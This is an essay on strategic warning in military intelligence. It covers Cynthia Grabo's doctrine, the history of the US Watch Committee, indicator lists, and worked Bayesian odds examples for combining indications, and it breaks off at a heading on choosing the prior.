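# Strategic warning as a judgment of probability

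## What strategic warning is and where the doctrine came from

Strategic warning is a judgment that a threat is probable, issued early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures. It is a term from military intelligence, where the threat has usually been an attack by a foreign state. American and British analysts began to treat warning as a speciality in the late 1940s, when Western governments feared Soviet expansion and still clearly remembered the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. One of the fullest accounts of how to do the work is by Cynthia Grabo, an American analyst who specialised in warning from 1949 until she retired some thirty years later. She held that nobody can prove in advance that an attack is coming, so a warning has to be based on incomplete and ambiguous evidence.

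### The terms

Tactical warning is notice that an attack is under way, or so close that the attacking forces are already moving and nobody can call them back. A radar operator can give it. Davis's *A Watchman for All Seasons*, an article for American intelligence officers, gives Paul Revere's ride of April 1775 as the best-known American case. Strategic warning comes earlier, while a government can still reinforce its defences or try to head off the conflict by diplomacy. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence*, a short monograph of 1987, points out that commanders who have had no strategic warning may ignore or misread tactical warning.

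The American military used the term more narrowly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary defined strategic warning as a notification, minutes to days or longer ahead, that hostilities might be imminent. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, thought this definition unrealistic, because a government may decide on war months before it attacks, and an analyst may detect that decision long before anyone can predict the date. She considered strategic warning to be the recognition that an attack is probable, whether or not it is imminent. She conceded that the line between strategic and tactical warning is blurred, and left open which kind a warning issued in the early afternoon of 20 August 1968, the day of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, would have been.

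An indicator is a step that analysts expect an adversary to take, or think it might take, before acting. They record these steps in advance on an indicator list. An indication is information that a listed step, or some other suggestive development, is occurring. "Recall of reservists" on a list is an indicator, and a report that reservists in a certain district have received their papers is an indication. The lists could be very detailed. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, written from inside the American warning system, describes one for embassy staff in Moscow, who might notice on an ordinary day that some underground stations had closed or that fire engines were missing from their usual places. Either observation could support a suspicion that civil defence preparations had begun.

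Some indications count against an attack, and others are ambiguous. Grabo's example is a Soviet build-up along the Chinese border. The arriving troops are a positive indication, the absence of wider mobilisation is probably a negative one, and a simultaneous offer to negotiate is ambiguous, since it may be sincere or a way to gain time. Analysts use the term "indications and warning" for the whole method of watching for listed indicators and judging what the observed indications mean.

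Current intelligence is the daily or crisis reporting of the newest information. A warning analyst searches that information for signs of a threat and reads it together with what arrived weeks or months before. A warning is also narrower than a long-range estimate of how another country's strength and policy are likely to develop, because it concerns whether that country is preparing to act.

### From check lists to the Watch Committee

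Grabo traces American warning work to about the time of the Berlin blockade of 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the city's western sectors. She repeats, without vouching for it, a story that President Truman grew tired of conflicting reports about Soviet plans and asked who was keeping track of all these indications. A few weeks before the blockade, General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had cabled Army Intelligence that he sensed a change in Soviet attitude and that war might come "with dramatic suddenness", though he had no data to support the feeling. In the second volume of the *Handbook*, Grabo treats the cable as typical of early political warning, which is accurate as a barometer but almost impossible to communicate to anyone who does not share the unease.

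Several people could work together from a check list. The historian Timothy Sayle, who has gone through the archives of the period, calls the Truman story possibly apocryphal and puts the beginning slightly earlier in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* (2025). After the Communist coup in Prague in February 1948, analysts in London and Washington looked for signs that the Red Army was about to seize Berlin, and the British gave the Americans a check list for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany. American officials seem to have used it to build a much longer list of 112 indicators. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London cut that list to 81 and approved a paper titled "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War".

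The agencies took longer to agree on who should use the lists. Early in 1949 the State Department suggested a committee to pool evidence about Soviet intentions, but the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) resisted because it saw the task as its own. Late that year the agencies settled for an informal network of "Check List officers", two from each agency. Grabo remembers at least two groups at work from early 1949, an inter-agency one under CIA auspices and another in Army Intelligence. By the spring of 1950, both were gravely concerned at the number of signs that the Communist states were preparing to attack somewhere. Their reports were informal and went to few readers, and she thinks policy-makers probably never saw them.

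North Korea attacked South Korea on 25 June 1950, while officials were still negotiating a charter for a Watch Committee. Within weeks, representatives of the armed services were meeting weekly under an Army chairman, and the State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI soon joined them. In January 1951 the group officially became the Watch Committee. Its mission was to "collect, evaluate, analyze and report indications of Soviet-Communist intentions of hostile action". In 1954 the government gave it a full-time inter-agency staff, the National Indications Center.

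Patton describes how the committee produced its weekly report. From Friday to Monday noon, the Center and the agencies screened incoming information. The Center circulated a preliminary agenda on Monday afternoon, and each agency held a preparatory meeting on Tuesday. The committee, a group of senior officers from the major agencies, met on Wednesday morning, reviewed the evidence for two or three hours and drafted its conclusions there. The conclusions went to government officials after the agency heads cleared them. Analysts spent Thursday correcting the summary of evidence, and the printed Watch Report went out on Friday morning. In an emergency the members could compress the cycle, and at least once the White House received a conclusion less than an hour after the committee was called to meet.

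In most weeks, Grabo recalls, the report concluded that the Soviet Union would not begin hostilities "in the near future", a phrase that could mean anything from a week to several months. She compares the routine report to insurance because, even when the judgment was negative, it gave some assurance that somebody had examined every possible indication.

Officials worried early on that the lists would encourage mechanical thinking. At the Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs, staff plugged each indication into a wall board, and as the plugs accumulated, an indicator changed from yellow to red to black. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, inspected the board in March 1954 and was unconvinced. Staff gave every indication the same weight, had no good way to represent a political situation, and tended not to re-evaluate old items. Crean noted that the whole board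 might turn black without a war following. A 1953 National Security Council report stated that conclusions about Soviet intentions had to be "tentative generalizations drawn from inadequate evidence", and Grabo's doctrine starts from the same premise.

The Watch Committee lasted until 1975. *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975), an internal memorandum, says the committee had drawn much criticism for a "least common denominator approach", in which the agencies reported only what all of them could accept. A Strategic Warning Staff with posts for ten analysts took over that March and reserved the right to offer its own interpretations.

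### Grabo's career and texts

Army Intelligence recruited Grabo from graduate school at the University of Chicago shortly after Pearl Harbor. She moved to warning work in 1949, was a senior researcher and writer for the Watch Committee throughout its existence, and then worked for the staff that succeeded it. She retired in December 1979 according to the note on the author in the 1987 monograph, or in 1980 according to the preface to her 2002 book.

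She wrote the *Handbook* in her own time and stressed that it was not an official project and did not necessarily represent the views of any agency. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless printed it as a classified work in three volumes, two in 1972 and the last in 1974. She complained that the agencies had concentrated on collecting more information, managing crises and processing data by computer, and had given little attention to warning as a problem of analysis. Few analysts met a real warning problem more than two or three times in a career, so she meant the *Handbook* to give them, at second hand, the experience they lacked.

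The 1987 monograph is a brief public introduction that the Association of Former Intelligence Officers published for university teaching. The main unclassified text is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a one-volume condensation of the *Handbook* edited by Jan Goldman, who taught warning at the Joint Military Intelligence College. Much of the wording is unchanged, but the book appeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and adds terrorism to the threats that warning should cover. It also changes one word in a statement central to the doctrine. In 1972 Grabo wrote that warning is not "a provable hypothesis"; the 2002 text has "a refutable hypothesis". The substance is the same, because in both versions Grabo adds that nobody can confirm or refute the hypothesis until it is too late. The complete manuscript became public only with *Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo and Goldman,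 2015), which includes the last ten chapters, kept classified by the government until then.

### What kind of evidence this is

These books contain a practitioner's generalisations, largely from cases she worked on, not a controlled study. In 1972 Grabo counted only a dozen or so problems in twenty years that deserved study as warning problems, and fewer still that she called classics. Most had become crises before anyone selected them for study, so one cannot tell from them how often the same pattern of indications appeared and nothing happened. Without knowing that, one cannot judge how much the pattern is worth as evidence. Successes are also hard to count. Grabo remarks in the monograph that "a non-event attracts no attention," and if a government heeds a warning and the adversary holds back, it can rarely show that the warning made the difference.

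Grabo was also an advocate of the indications method, whose record she calls demonstrably good. In its defence, both the *Handbook* and the 2002 book open with an anecdote about a meeting at which someone recalled that indications analysts had correctly forecast the North Korean attack and, later in 1950, the Chinese intervention in the same war. A newcomer answered that they "can't have done a very good job, because no one believed you". In the monograph, though, she writes that the North Korean attack caught the intelligence agencies largely by surprise. Both statements can be true, since a few analysts may see what their agencies do not. Davis adds that there had been repeated warnings about North Korea during the year before the attack, and that similar troop activity had each time turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. Someone who warns all year will be right when the attack comes,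 so to judge the analysts' skill we also need to know how many warnings came to nothing. Grabo does not give that number when she claims the method has a good record.

Her testimony is better on how warnings go wrong inside an organisation. She watched this happen for three decades as a member of the staff that wrote the reports, and could compare what the files contained with what officials had learned from them. Sayle's archival work adds British origins and many bureaucratic quarrels to her history of the Watch Committee, but it does not change the outline of that history or provide evidence on whether her advice improves analysts' judgments.

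### The doctrine in six propositions

In the opening chapter of *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo sets out what warning is and is not. Her argument comes down to the following.

1. A warning is an assessment of probability. Nobody can prove beforehand an event that depends on the decisions of other people.
2. Indications do not produce a warning by their sheer number. A few may be enough and a great many may fail to convince, because their force depends on how people interpret them.
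3. Sound warning needs exhaustive research. The analyst has to review everything relevant that has arrived over weeks and months, since the latest report is often not the most useful one.
4. Agreement among many participants does not make a judgment more likely to be correct than that of experienced analysts who know all the available information. The views of a qualified minority need a proper hearing.
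5. Decision-makers will usually have to accept judgments that are less firm, and rest on less hard evidence, than they would like.
6. A warning does not exist until the decision-maker has received it and understands that it is a warning. If action was necessary and nobody took it, the warning has failed, however good the analysis.

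## Why a warning cannot be proved before the event

Grabo's claim that nobody can prove a warning in advance follows from three premises. An attack depends on people who may change their minds. The evidence about their plans is incomplete, often late and open to dispute. And an analyst who waits for better evidence may use up the time in which a government could have acted.

### The argument

Grabo distinguishes between events that follow from laws of nature and events that depend on what people decide. In the last week of August 1939, nearly everyone recognised that war was about to break out in Europe, but in her view nobody could have proved it even then. An analyst could have said only that war was almost certain.

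Grabo accepts only immediate access to the adversary's decision, or to the order that carries it out, as a conclusive indication of an intention to attack. Even then, the leaders may postpone the attack or call it off. The Dutch had something close to this access in the first winter of the Second World War. Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told their military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking Western Europe, from 12 November 1939 to 10 May 1940. Hitler postponed the attack 29 times, according to a count Grabo repeats. Oster was right about the plan each time, but until May the dates passed without an attack. Grabo calls such warnings "valid when issued". She also cites figures from Barton Whaley's study of deception and surprise to show how often dates change in war. Of 162 operations with a fixed starting date, about 44 per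 cent began late and another 5 per cent began early.

Analysts rarely have a source like Oster. In a crisis, the number of items an analyst should deal with may rise tenfold, while foreign newspapers go untranslated and some reports arrive too late to inform the judgment. People who have read the same reports still disagree about them. Grabo says it is not unusual for one analyst to put the chance of hostile action at 60 to 80 per cent, another at 35 to 45 per cent and a third at 10 to 20 per cent.

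A scholar with evidence like this would normally wait for more. Grabo argues that a warning analyst should reach some conclusion today, because tomorrow may be too late, and she thinks rigorous academic training can make this harder. Waiting may not bring better evidence. The most visible preparations, such as large troop deployments and supply movements, often begin weeks or months before an attack, and outsiders can see little of the last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders. After a crisis, some analysts said that "warning ran out" ten days or two weeks before the attack.

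A warning cannot be proved, however good the intelligence is, because the event depends on human decisions. In practice, analysts are also short of evidence and time, so they usually have to judge when they are well short of even the near certainty of August 1939.

### Neither a fact nor a "refutable hypothesis"

Grabo argues that warning is a product of reasoning, although people in government often ask whether they "had warning" of an event as if a good collection system would deliver it. Officials may know that a division has moved to the border, but they can only infer that its government means to use it, and two officials who accept the fact may differ about the inference.

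Her denial that a warning is a "refutable hypothesis" needs more care. A hypothesis is refutable if some observation would show it to be false. Six weeks without an attack would refute the warning "State X will attack state Y within six weeks", but too late to help the person who has to decide.

Many warnings are hard to refute even afterwards. If a warning gives no date, a single quiet week does not count against its claim that an attack is probable. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 70 per cent and none comes, the analyst may still have judged well, and only a long run of such judgments can show whether the percentages are reliable. If the government heeded the warning and no attack came, Grabo expects some people to say that there was never a threat.

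### The courtroom comparison

Grabo compares presenting indications to a government with presenting testimony to a court. She lists reasons why a jury might hesitate despite a mass of evidence, and most of them have a counterpart in intelligence. Other witnesses may dispute the main witness's account. Important witnesses may be missing, just as a vital report may not have arrived. The evidence may be circumstantial, the motive may be unclear, and the defendant may have a good reputation and have never done such a thing before. The judge may also exclude important material. In intelligence, specialists who keep count of foreign military units can do the same by refusing to consider a troop movement that does not yet meet their standard of confirmation.

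The comparison explains well why good evidence may fail to persuade, but it is a poor guide to how much evidence a government should demand. A criminal court judges a past act, so it can adjourn until a missing witness appears without the facts of the case changing. A government that waits for more evidence may be attacked in the meantime. Courts also presume innocence, because most societies think it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. A government that made the same presumption would have to assume peace until somebody proved that an attack was coming, and if Grabo is right, nobody could ever prove that.

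The lack of proof does not justify assuming that an adversary intends to attack. Grabo argues against always reporting the worst case, since an intelligence service that did so would soon lose all credibility.

### What analysts can check in advance

Parts of a warning can be tested before the event. A warning rests on smaller claims, such as that the army has called up reservists, and analysts can often check these. If a country is preparing a large attack, analysts should also expect to see certain steps. Grabo insists that some indicators are unambiguous. Full national mobilisation, the formation of wartime commands and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders rarely happen except before a war. If analysts can establish that an essential preparation has not taken place, or that the army is sending experienced troops home, an early attack becomes less likely. Grabo writes that in some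 cases knowing what has not occurred is the most important factor.

This test works only if the analysts would have seen the step had the adversary taken it. Grabo warns against the phrase "we have no evidence that" when analysts had little chance of getting the evidence. A field report of no troop movements means little until headquarters knows which parts of the country the observer visited. Before the North Korean attack of June 1950, there was little sign of urgency or crisis, but American collection on North Korea was so limited that this was very weak evidence against an attack.

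The absence of an expected sign counts against a warning only if the expectation was right. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel. American analysts assumed that China, if it were serious, would act before North Korean resistance collapsed. As resistance collapsed over the following weeks and no Chinese forces appeared, the inter-agency warning committee recorded an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention. Within about a week, on 26 October, American forces met Chinese troops in Korea. The analysts had taken the delay as evidence about China's intentions, when in fact their assumption about timing was wrong.

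Japanese intelligence had followed the Soviet build-up in the Far East since December 1944. In the summer of 1945 it concluded that the Soviet Union would attack in Manchuria and would be ready at any time after 1 August. The attack came on the night of 8 August. The Japanese could check their estimate of Soviet readiness against the troops and supplies arriving, but they had no immediate warning of the date of the attack.

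### Decisions already taken and decisions still open

An analyst may not know whether a country will attack because its leaders are hiding their decision or because they have not yet decided. An agent with access to the minutes of the leaders' meeting could discover a hidden decision, but no agent can supply the answer if the leaders have not decided. A task force appointed by the Director of Central Intelligence made this point in a 1992 report, writing that intelligence cannot easily anticipate decisions "that the subject actors themselves have not yet made" (quoted in Proctor, 2024, *The Warning Renaissance*, a monograph for the National Intelligence University).

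Grabo thought that analysts assumed too readily that a decision was still open. Her example is the report that a deployment increases the enemy's capability to attack, "if he should decide to do so". Large forces do not move unless somebody has decided something. The phrase suggests to an official that there is still plenty of time, and perhaps that the intelligence services will know when the decision comes. Her definition of strategic warning, which Proctor quotes, is an assessment that the enemy has decided, or probably has decided, to use force. Such a warning is mainly a claim about the present, so somebody with the right access could confirm it, but nobody can prove that the leaders will keep to their decision.

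Grabo also recognises that leaders often decide in stages. They may order preparations in case they are needed, extend them later, and give final approval only when other methods have failed. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet leaders tried one form of pressure after another on Czechoslovakia before invading. There may have been weeks when the question "have they decided to invade?" had no true answer. But their determination to regain control was already clear, and Grabo treats the number of methods they tried as a sign of how serious they were.

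If the adversary has not yet decided whether to attack, the response to a warning may change the decision. Grabo notes that a large mobilisation may deter the adversary but may also provoke a first strike that would not otherwise have come. The probability of attack therefore depends on what the government does, so an analyst cannot give one figure that covers every response. It is more useful to say how likely an attack is if the government does nothing and how likely it is if the government reinforces.

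Grabo is not consistent about what she means by probability. She writes that the probability of the attacks on Pearl Harbor and South Korea "was actually very high", and that the Americans did not know it. Later she adopts subjective probability, a person's degree of belief. The earlier remark makes sense if it means that anyone who knew the facts would have had good reason to expect an attack. This reading works when leaders have already decided to attack and hidden their decision, but while they are still undecided, the facts may not yet make an attack highly probable.

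### Probability or possibility

Warning specialists also disagree about what a warning should tell an official. Grabo treats every warning as an assessment of probabilities, and the best argument for doing so is that the analyst must then take a position. She says that one of the most common "crimes" in warning is to list several things an adversary might do without indicating which is most likely. Such a list is little help to an official who has to choose between preparations, and its author can claim to have been right whatever happens.

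Grabo thinks warnings can also cover unlikely events. She believes that a judgment in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led the Navy to disperse the fleet. How probable an attack should be before somebody acts depends on how harmful a missed attack and a false alarm would each be.

Proctor derived seven principles of warning from the published literature and consultations with practitioners. One of them calls for a mindset "focused on possibilities over probabilities". He contrasts this with ordinary intelligence analysis, in which an agency settles on the most likely outcome and then keeps to that judgment. The case for his view is that nobody can estimate the probability of a threat that nobody has thought of, and an agency that has settled on a judgment has little reason to look for threats it has not considered.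 The 1992 task force gave this view some support when it found that warning analysts succeeded in identifying threatening developments because they set out to find them, which other analysts mostly did not.

Proctor's method can establish that many specialists think this way, but not that the mindset improves detection. His principle is also easier to apply to what he calls "exploratory warning", a broad search for threats that informs plans and budgets, than to "explicit warning", which has to persuade someone with the authority to act. Thinking about possibilities is clearly useful in the search, but the official will want to know how likely the threat is.

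A third account is Jack Davis's paper *Strategic Warning* (2003), published after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Davis, a CIA specialist in analytic methods, is not the Davis who wrote *A Watchman for All Seasons*. He assumes that no intelligence service can detect every plot, so he assigns the forecasting of particular incidents to tactical warning, a term he uses more broadly than Grabo does. For him, strategic warning concerns changes in the level or character of a danger that should make a government reconsider its defences, well before there are signs of a specific attack. Its aim is "damage limitation not predictive accuracy". He compares the government to a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still install lights, better locks and an alarm.

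This account's strength is that preparations may work even when the forecast fails. Davis considers the emphasis on specific prediction a root cause of the best-known warning failures. In September 1962 the American agencies judged that the Soviet Union would not install nuclear weapons in Cuba, partly because they did not know how badly informed Khrushchev was about how serious American warnings were. Davis would choose most subjects for warning by their potential damage rather than their likelihood, and his examples include a collapse of political stability in Mexico or Pakistan. Grabo tied warning more closely to military action and thought it unfair to expect anyone to predict coups and assassinations.

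Davis has a procedure to keep warning analysis from becoming worst-case speculation. Suppose analysts believe that a friendly government is safe because its security forces are loyal. The warning analyst asks whether something else, such as public anger about the economy, might matter more, and whether junior officers would obey an order to suppress a protest. The analyst then names events that could set off a crisis and signs that one is approaching, such as changes in church sermons or the price of rice. Other people can check those signs even if nobody can put a probability on the government's fall.

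The choice between these accounts affects how anyone can judge a warning afterwards. If an analyst states a probability and a time limit, others can score that judgment together with many similar ones. A statement that something is possible is almost never wrong, and the damage that preparations prevented is hard to measure. Davis runs into this difficulty over 11 September. He writes that, on the public record, the agencies gave strategic warning and officials received and believed it, but the government did not take protective measures to match. Whether this was a failure of strategic warning, he says, depends largely on "where one places the goal posts". It was a failure by Grabo's standard, which counts the response as well as the analysis.

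The accounts are largely compatible. Proctor's principle and Davis's choice of subjects mainly concern which threats to examine, while Grabo's rule concerns what to say about them afterward. They conflict over threats whose likelihood nobody can estimate with confidence. Davis accepts that such threats exist, and a precise percentage would then suggest knowledge the analyst does not have. But he also says that security resources are limited and that officials must decide which of many plausible threats deserve preparation. If the analyst does not give them even a rough range of likelihood, they will have to guess it themselves, usually with less knowledge of the evidence.

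## Turning scattered indications into a probability

Analysts have to combine many separate reports to give an official even a rough range of likelihood. Some of these reports are wrong, and most could have an innocent explanation. Bayes' theorem, an eighteenth-century rule of probability, shows how to combine them but does not supply the numbers, and most of the difficulty in warning work is in estimating those numbers.

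### Compiling an indicator list

Grabo describes three kinds of knowledge that go into an indicator list. Logic and long precedent show that a country planning an attack must at least supply its forces, alert or move them, and issue the order. Knowledge of that country's military doctrine makes the items more specific, so "mobilization of manpower" may become a dozen or more separate steps. Analysts also study what the country did in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because if a crisis fades away, nobody can be sure which measures were real preparations. American analysts refined their Soviet lists after watching the preparations for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

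Analysts once sorted the items into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations, but with experience they dropped most of these divisions. Some of the Soviet units that entered Czechoslovakia on 20 August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border on 7 and 8 May. One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, and the army then took it back. Anyone who treated issuing ammunition as a last-minute step would have expected an invasion three months too early. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, the Soviet army completed all its preparations within days.

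A good list includes steps that analysts will probably never detect, in case someone reports one. Even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the listed items, and even the best collection system will observe fewer. Grabo suspects that the main benefit comes from compiling the list, because the people who do it have to work out in detail how the adversary would go to war. More recently, Batchelder proposed a related technique in *Combating Surprise*, in which CIA analysts lay out the path of steps or conditions that would have to lead to the event they are forecasting.

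### From an observation to an indication

A report becomes an indication when an analyst judges that it may bear on what the adversary will do. In the *Handbook*, Grabo separates this selection from two further judgments. The analyst must first decide what the reports establish, such as whether several together show that mobilisation is in progress, before asking what the mobilisation is for.

The meaning of a report may depend on background knowledge that nobody has readily available. When the Cuban missile crisis began in 1962, American intelligence received reports that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one". The people responsible for warning could not find out through their channels whether this was the highest or lowest state of Soviet readiness. The answer was in Soviet documents the Americans already held, but nobody found it until the crisis was over.

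Analysts may also hold a report back until they have confirmed it. Two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, but the specialists who counted enemy units took ten months to accept that they were there. Once they had accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later arrivals. The early evidence was sufficient by the standards analysts later adopted, so Grabo attributes the ten-month delay to its novelty.

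### Why analysts cannot simply count

A long list of indicators includes many things that armies also do in peacetime, so several may appear in an ordinary month. This is one reason for Grabo's rule that sheer numbers do not make a warning. The same indicator may also mean different things at different times. Analysts would probably dismiss a partial mobilisation as an exercise if relations were calm, but it would alarm them in a political crisis.

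She advises asking how often each development has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that did not lead to war, and how likely it is to occur except in preparation for war. If even a few preparations nearly unique to war appear, she writes, the odds of war rise materially. Bayes' theorem can be used to calculate by how much.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior probability is the probability an analyst gives an event before considering a new piece of evidence. The calculation is easier with odds, which are the probability that the event will happen divided by the probability that it will not. A probability of 5 per cent gives odds of 0.05 divided by 0.95, or 1 to 19.

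The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the threat is not real. Bayes' rule then says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence is equally likely whether or not an attack is coming. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Evidence is diagnostic if its ratio is far from 1. Grabo's questions about rarity concern the denominator, the probability of seeing the development when no attack is coming.

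Suppose that an analyst gives a 5 per cent chance that state X will attack state Y within six months. Three indications then arrive:

- A traveller reports that X is recalling reservists near the border, and the analyst thinks this report four times as likely if X is planning an attack as if it is not.
- A friendly embassy reports that X's army in the same district is getting ready for operations, with a ratio of 3.
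- X cancels leave for its officers, with a ratio of 2.5.

The traveller's report raises the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17 per cent. The embassy's report raises the probability to about 39 per cent, and the cancellation of leave raises it to about 61 per cent, or odds of 30:19. Together the three reports multiplied the odds by 30, though no single report made an attack likely.

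The rule also shows why counting indications can mislead. Ten indications with a ratio of 1.1 each would multiply the odds by only about 2.6 and raise the same 5 per cent prior to 12 per cent, whereas a single indication with a ratio of 20 would raise it to 51 per cent.

An analyst can apply the same reasoning to a report that may be false, without having to accept or reject it outright. Suppose that X would recall reservists in 80 per cent of cases before an attack and in 8 per cent otherwise. If the analyst were certain of the recall, the ratio would be 10. But suppose the analyst has only a report from travellers, who report a recall 70 per cent of the time when it is happening and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. The chance of receiving the report is then 58 per cent if X is planning an attack and about 15 per cent if it is not, so the ratio falls to about 4. The doubtful report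 is weaker evidence than a confirmed one, but the analyst can use it during the months specialists spend trying to confirm it.

### When two reports have one source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the indications are independent both when we assume that X is planning an attack and when we assume that it is not. Under each assumption, learning of one indication must not change the probability of the others.

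Suppose the analyst discovers that the embassy official had spoken to the same traveller and inferred the army's preparations from his story about the reservists. The embassy's report then adds nothing, because it would have arrived whenever the traveller told his story, whether or not X was planning an attack. Its ratio is therefore 1 instead of 3. The remaining indications multiply the odds by 10, and the probability of an attack is about 34 per cent instead of 61. If the official had also seen some evidence himself, the ratio might be 1.5 and the probability about 44 per cent.

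This kind of false confirmation is a constant danger in a crisis. Grabo describes a flood of situation reports repeating raw information that analysts had received 48 hours earlier. A hurried reader can mistake the repetition for further support. Grabo tells analysts to keep the basic report, with its original source, an evaluation of it and the date of the event, and says they can do without the summaries. With those details, an analyst can at least see which reports originated with the same person.

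Even reports from separate sources may have a common innocent cause. Suppose that in peacetime X's army holds a large exercise one week in ten, and that it cancels leave and fills the railways with military traffic in those weeks and no others. Suppose also that it would certainly do both before an attack. Each sign alone has a ratio of 10, so an analyst who multiplied the two ratios would get 100. But in peacetime both signs appear together one week in ten, so the correct ratio for the pair is also 10.

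### The Ramsey and Boerner study

In the early 1960s the National Indications Center, which staffed the Watch Committee, had a list of 123 indicators for the Soviet Union and its allies. Ramsey and Boerner, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*, tried to measure which indicators would distinguish one kind of hostile action from another. They began with seven hypotheses: premeditated surprise attack, pre-emptive attack, escalation from limited to general war, limited war, guerrilla warfare, diplomatic crisis without military intent, and military suppression of an internal conflict. They listed these across the top of a chart and a sample of 28 indicators down the side, much as analysts later did in Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses.

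Five people familiar with warning scored every indicator against every hypothesis, making 196 judgments each. A score of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, −2 that it strongly opposed it, and 0 that it made no difference. The judges agreed closely on many indicators, although some used the extreme scores more readily than others. On other indicators they hardly agreed. When Ramsey and Boerner asked for written reasons, some disagreements proved to be deep, while others arose because the judges understood the hypotheses differently. After the terms were clarified, the judges scored again, and much of the discrepancy disappeared.

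Ramsey and Boerner then worked out a fuller way of stating a hypothesis, which specified the attacker, the area attacked, the degree of surprise, the forces, weapons and targets, and any diplomatic or economic measures that came with the attack. They could describe Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of the Korean War in this form. The scheme allowed several hundred thousand combinations in principle, but they thought probably fewer than fifty were plausible.

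For the statistical analysis, they returned to the original seven hypotheses and cut the list to eight indicators, including forward deployment of long-range bombers, new code systems and a sudden softening of propaganda. They averaged the five judges' scores to give each hypothesis a profile. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had the most similar profiles. They then used an IBM 709 computer to combine the eight indicators into new dimensions and plot the hypotheses on a flat graph. Two dimensions held 76 per cent of the information in the profiles, 52 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other.

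On the graph, limited war, guerrilla warfare and internal suppression lay close together, with diplomatic crisis nearby and premeditated and pre-emptive attack on the opposite side. Consultation between Soviet-bloc leaders pulled hypotheses towards the limited conflicts, while expanded submarine operations, new code systems and softer propaganda pulled them towards general war. Ramsey and Boerner found it hardest to explain the position of premeditated surprise attack, which they had expected to lie near pre-emptive attack. It lay about midway between pre-emption and escalation on one axis, perhaps because the judges were unsure what part deception would play.

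Ramsey and Boerner found it encouraging that an "objective and dispassionate" statistical procedure had confirmed their intuitions. The arithmetic was objective, but its only input was the opinions of five specialists, so the result shows that those opinions had a coherent pattern, not that the indicators would distinguish real attacks. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged most of the reasons for caution. The specialists scored general descriptions such as "major deployment" without dates, quantities or places. They were not told what international situation to assume, and they considered each indicator separately, although analysts normally read several together. Nobody allowed for how often each step occurs or how likely anyone was to detect it.

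For warning, the choice of hypotheses is a more serious limit. All seven concern a crisis or hostile action, and none describes an ordinary week. An analyst who already knows that something is wrong may therefore be able to use the scores to judge what it is, but cannot use them to judge how much an indicator raises the odds that anything is wrong. The scores are also not likelihood ratios, because the judges rated how acceptable a hypothesis became once they assumed the indicator was present. A judge who thought a surprise attack very unlikely might have given it lower scores for that reason.

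### Bayesian methods in the agencies

The CIA held trials of Bayesian analysis in the 1960s and 1970s. Grabo, who wrote her main account in the early 1970s, describes probabilistic information processing, a technique that had recently been tested a good deal. People judge how strongly each item of evidence supports each hypothesis, and a calculation combines their judgments. She reports that studies had found people too conservative when they combined evidence by intuition. With the technique, they revised their estimates more fully after strong evidence and sometimes reached much higher odds.

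This finding is relevant to warning, where analysts have often failed to draw an alarming conclusion from alarming evidence. But higher odds are an improvement only if the evidence justifies them. Experimenters can check this when people judge from a few draws which of two bags of coloured chips somebody is holding, because that problem has a known answer, but no one can calculate the correct probability of a war. The likelihood ratios are themselves judgments, and if they are too high, following them faithfully will make the final estimate too high.

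Grabo lists other advantages that do not depend on the arithmetic, some of them taken from the technique's proponents. Analysts have to consider each item against every hypothesis, including the ones they dislike. When their estimates differ widely, they have to explain why, and may find that one of them has never seen a report that another considers vital. She also sees a risk that statistical treatment will make poor data look more accurate than they are.

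Her account suggests several reasons why the method did not become routine. In a crisis, analysts could barely keep up with reading the reports, let alone score each one against several hypotheses. The method also required agencies to go through the evidence together, but they tended to arrive at joint meetings with settled positions and discuss those instead. In the *Handbook*, Grabo also reports that most experts on indications thought it could be dangerous to give much weight to a computer's judgment in strategic warning. They had too few comparable cases and no way to check whether some of the most important information was valid. An adversary could also plant a large body of consistent false evidence, which might sway a calculation more than it would a suspicious analyst. And the person who chose what to enter, normally someone fairly junior, might have more influence over the result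 than the policy-maker.

The last objection also applies to intuitive judgment, since an analyst who leaves out a report changes the conclusion whether or not anyone uses a computer. A written calculation at least lets a colleague see what the analyst included. The objections about the lack of time and comparable cases are harder to answer. Grabo preferred a simpler discipline, in which analysts answer "yes or no or maybe" to whether each item is a likely preparation for war. Analysts still examine the evidence carefully, but they have to combine the answers in their heads, and the experiments had found that people were too conservative when they did this.

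### Choosing the prior

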